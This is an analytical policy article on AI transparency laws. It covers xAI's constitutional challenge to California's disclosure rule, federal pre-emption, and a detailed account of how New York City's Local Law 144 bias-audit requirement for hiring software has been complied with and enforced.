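Laws that require companies to publish information face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects companies against some forms of compelled speech, and xAI argues that California violates it by requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A court denied xAI's first request to suspend that law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

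The outcome depends largely on how closely the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information, and California wants a more lenient one. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who helped write a brief against xAI, expects the courts to favour the state, but warns that repeated requests to suspend such laws could delay disclosure while models become more capable. According to Sokhansanj, OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that the duty is unbearable.

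Congress could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 it rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In September 2026 OpenAI was still urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

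If Congress bans state laws written specifically for AI and puts nothing in their place, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would no longer be enforceable. The FTC Act would remain, and general consumer protection laws like the one Bonta is using probably would too. Officials could still sue a developer that broke a specific promise, but developers would not have to make such promises.

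## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

New York City officials have set how employers must measure the fairness of their hiring software, whereas a developer in California can rewrite its own safety framework. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues.

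A rule is binding if people have a legal duty to follow it, and it is enforced if officials look for breaches and act on enough of them to change how people behave. A speed limit binds drivers even on a road the police never patrol, but regular drivers there soon learn that they can ignore it. Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to show how large the gap between legal duty and enforcement can be.

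### From fairness to a fraction

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that software will assess them. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for ISO certification.

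The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who get through, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

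Suppose Rowan uses its hiring software in New York. It invites 52% of applicants from group A and 31% of those from group B, so group B's impact ratio is 31 ÷ 52, or about 0.60. To calculate this, the auditor doesn't need to know which applicants were qualified. The ratio compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, and Rowan's equal error rates don't affect it.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations matter because a tool can look perfectly even without them:

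| Invited | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Men and women have the same selection rate here, and so do groups A and B, so all those ratios are 1. But men from group B and women from group A each have a ratio of only 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

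An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. But this also hides the results for the smallest groups. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors used this exception to leave out a fifth of the ratios, and most of the omitted ratios concerned indigenous people.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so Rowan could publish 0.60, or even 0.10, and fully comply. Rowan must still follow other discrimination laws. The city did not adopt the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal officials have long used. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and should be investigated further. Rowan would have to invite 42 people from group B instead of 31 to exceed 0.8. As Wright and colleagues interpret the law, its drafters expected applicants to avoid employers with poor figures,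 and expected employers to then look for fairer software.

### What 155 students could find

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

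Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The figure for notices is probably too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices that employers send to applicants. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

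Applicants would struggle to use the audits even where they exist. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as audits were audits, and the rest included privacy notices and diversity reports. None of the audits contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the impact ratio couldn't tell whether the company's human recruiters were more biased than its software, since no law requires employers to compare the two.

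The published audits probably overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

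An employer can have a good financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. Suppose an audit would cost Rowan $20,000, and publishing the 0.60 would raise the chance of a $2 million discrimination claim by five percentage points. Obeying the law would then cost Rowan $120,000 on average. Ignoring it would cost less on average if Rowan's chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year were below about 22%. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour for published audits could reduce employers' fear of such claims.

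### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The 373 employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no hiring software, or concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may never have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have hidden the results. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate what share of employers break the law.

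Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two of the others supplied audits, and the third had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

The definition makes such arguments easy. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If Rowan's software alone decides who gets an interview, the law applies. If Rowan then gives the software's score a weight of 30%, a recruiter's reading of the CV 35% and a written test 35%, it needs no audit because the score no longer outweighs the other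 criteria. The software is the same and may still push group B down the list.

Rowan makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to report it to anyone. To challenge it, an official would need to know how Rowan's recruiters make decisions, and the written procedure may not describe that accurately. Two employers can use identical software but have different duties, so someone who applies to both may be protected by an audit at only one.

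Even an employer that accepts the duty may publish a figure that reveals little about its own hiring. Most employers rent their software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's model and training data. An employer may also pool its data with those of other companies that use the same tool, so most of the applicants counted in its ratio may have applied elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that an employer may exclude some historical data if it discloses this, and that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

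### The Comptroller checks the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. They work for a firm that sells such audits and benefits if employers worry about enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

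DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had already published an audit. The agency was therefore checking the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply, and its review could not have found an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received only two in the whole period. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

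Misdirected calls only partly explain why there were so few complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints were also misdirected, the two that got through would imply that people made about eight in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants probably never learn that software rejected them, let alone whether the law required an audit of it. Those who do find out can't sue under Local Law 144.

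DCWP had not wanted to enforce the law in this form. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also describes an "education-first approach" and mentions that the agency had received few complaints. The city's technology office was available to assess whether a tool fell under the law, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when deciding on potential violations.

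DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but an agency that waits for complaints and inspects only companies with published audits would be unlikely to find any. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

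Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. DCWP can at least read public websites, as it did in its review of the 32 companies. It would need stronger powers to force an employer that has published nothing to hand over its hiring procedures.

### A tougher agency since January 2026

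Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. The agency has since gained money, staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

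The agency's early cases were mostly about matters other than hiring software. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes action on hidden fees, subscriptions and unpaid wages. In one case, DCWP won more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. Unlike people who have paid an illegal fee, people rejected by software usually have neither evidence of a violation nor a reason to complain, so the same effort will produce fewer cases under Local Law 144 unless officials look for violations themselves.

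Employers' duties had not changed by August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same duties that applied in 2023. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP to receive complaints and recommend action. A separate law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but adds no duties for private employers.

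Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a poor result can itself be a violation there. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's bias tests in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to run them.

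### Which weaknesses voluntary schemes share

Four causes of weak compliance are easy to confuse because they all produce the same empty web page:

| Cause | Under Local Law 144 | In voluntary schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The law covers a score only if it carries enough weight in the decision | Similar, since terms such as "independent" are often undefined |
| Discretion | The employer decides whether its tool is covered | Greater, because a company can also refuse to take part |
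| Reliance on complaints | Applicants seldom know enough to complain | Similar, and often nobody has a duty to respond |
| Small penalties | A fine may cost less than a discrimination claim | Usually no fines, though a company can lose a certificate or its reputation |

Raising the fines would achieve little by itself. If Rowan saw only a 1% chance of getting caught, publishing the audit would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $12 million. Much smaller fines would be enough if detection were more likely.

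Wright and colleagues first suggest changing the law's definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Rowan could then no longer avoid the law by lowering the score's weight from 40% to 30%. The paper also recommends that employers file their audits in a standard format in one public register. That would spare applicants a long search. The students clicked through 19 pages on average when looking for an audit, and often found none.

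The register would still not reveal employers that wrongly claim to use no such software. The city could require every employer above a certain size to file a short annual statement naming its hiring tools or declaring that it has none. DCWP could compare the statements with software vendors' customer lists and inspect a random sample. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law, and one that lied would have left written evidence. The organisers of a voluntary scheme could ask for the same statement, but only from companies that had joined.
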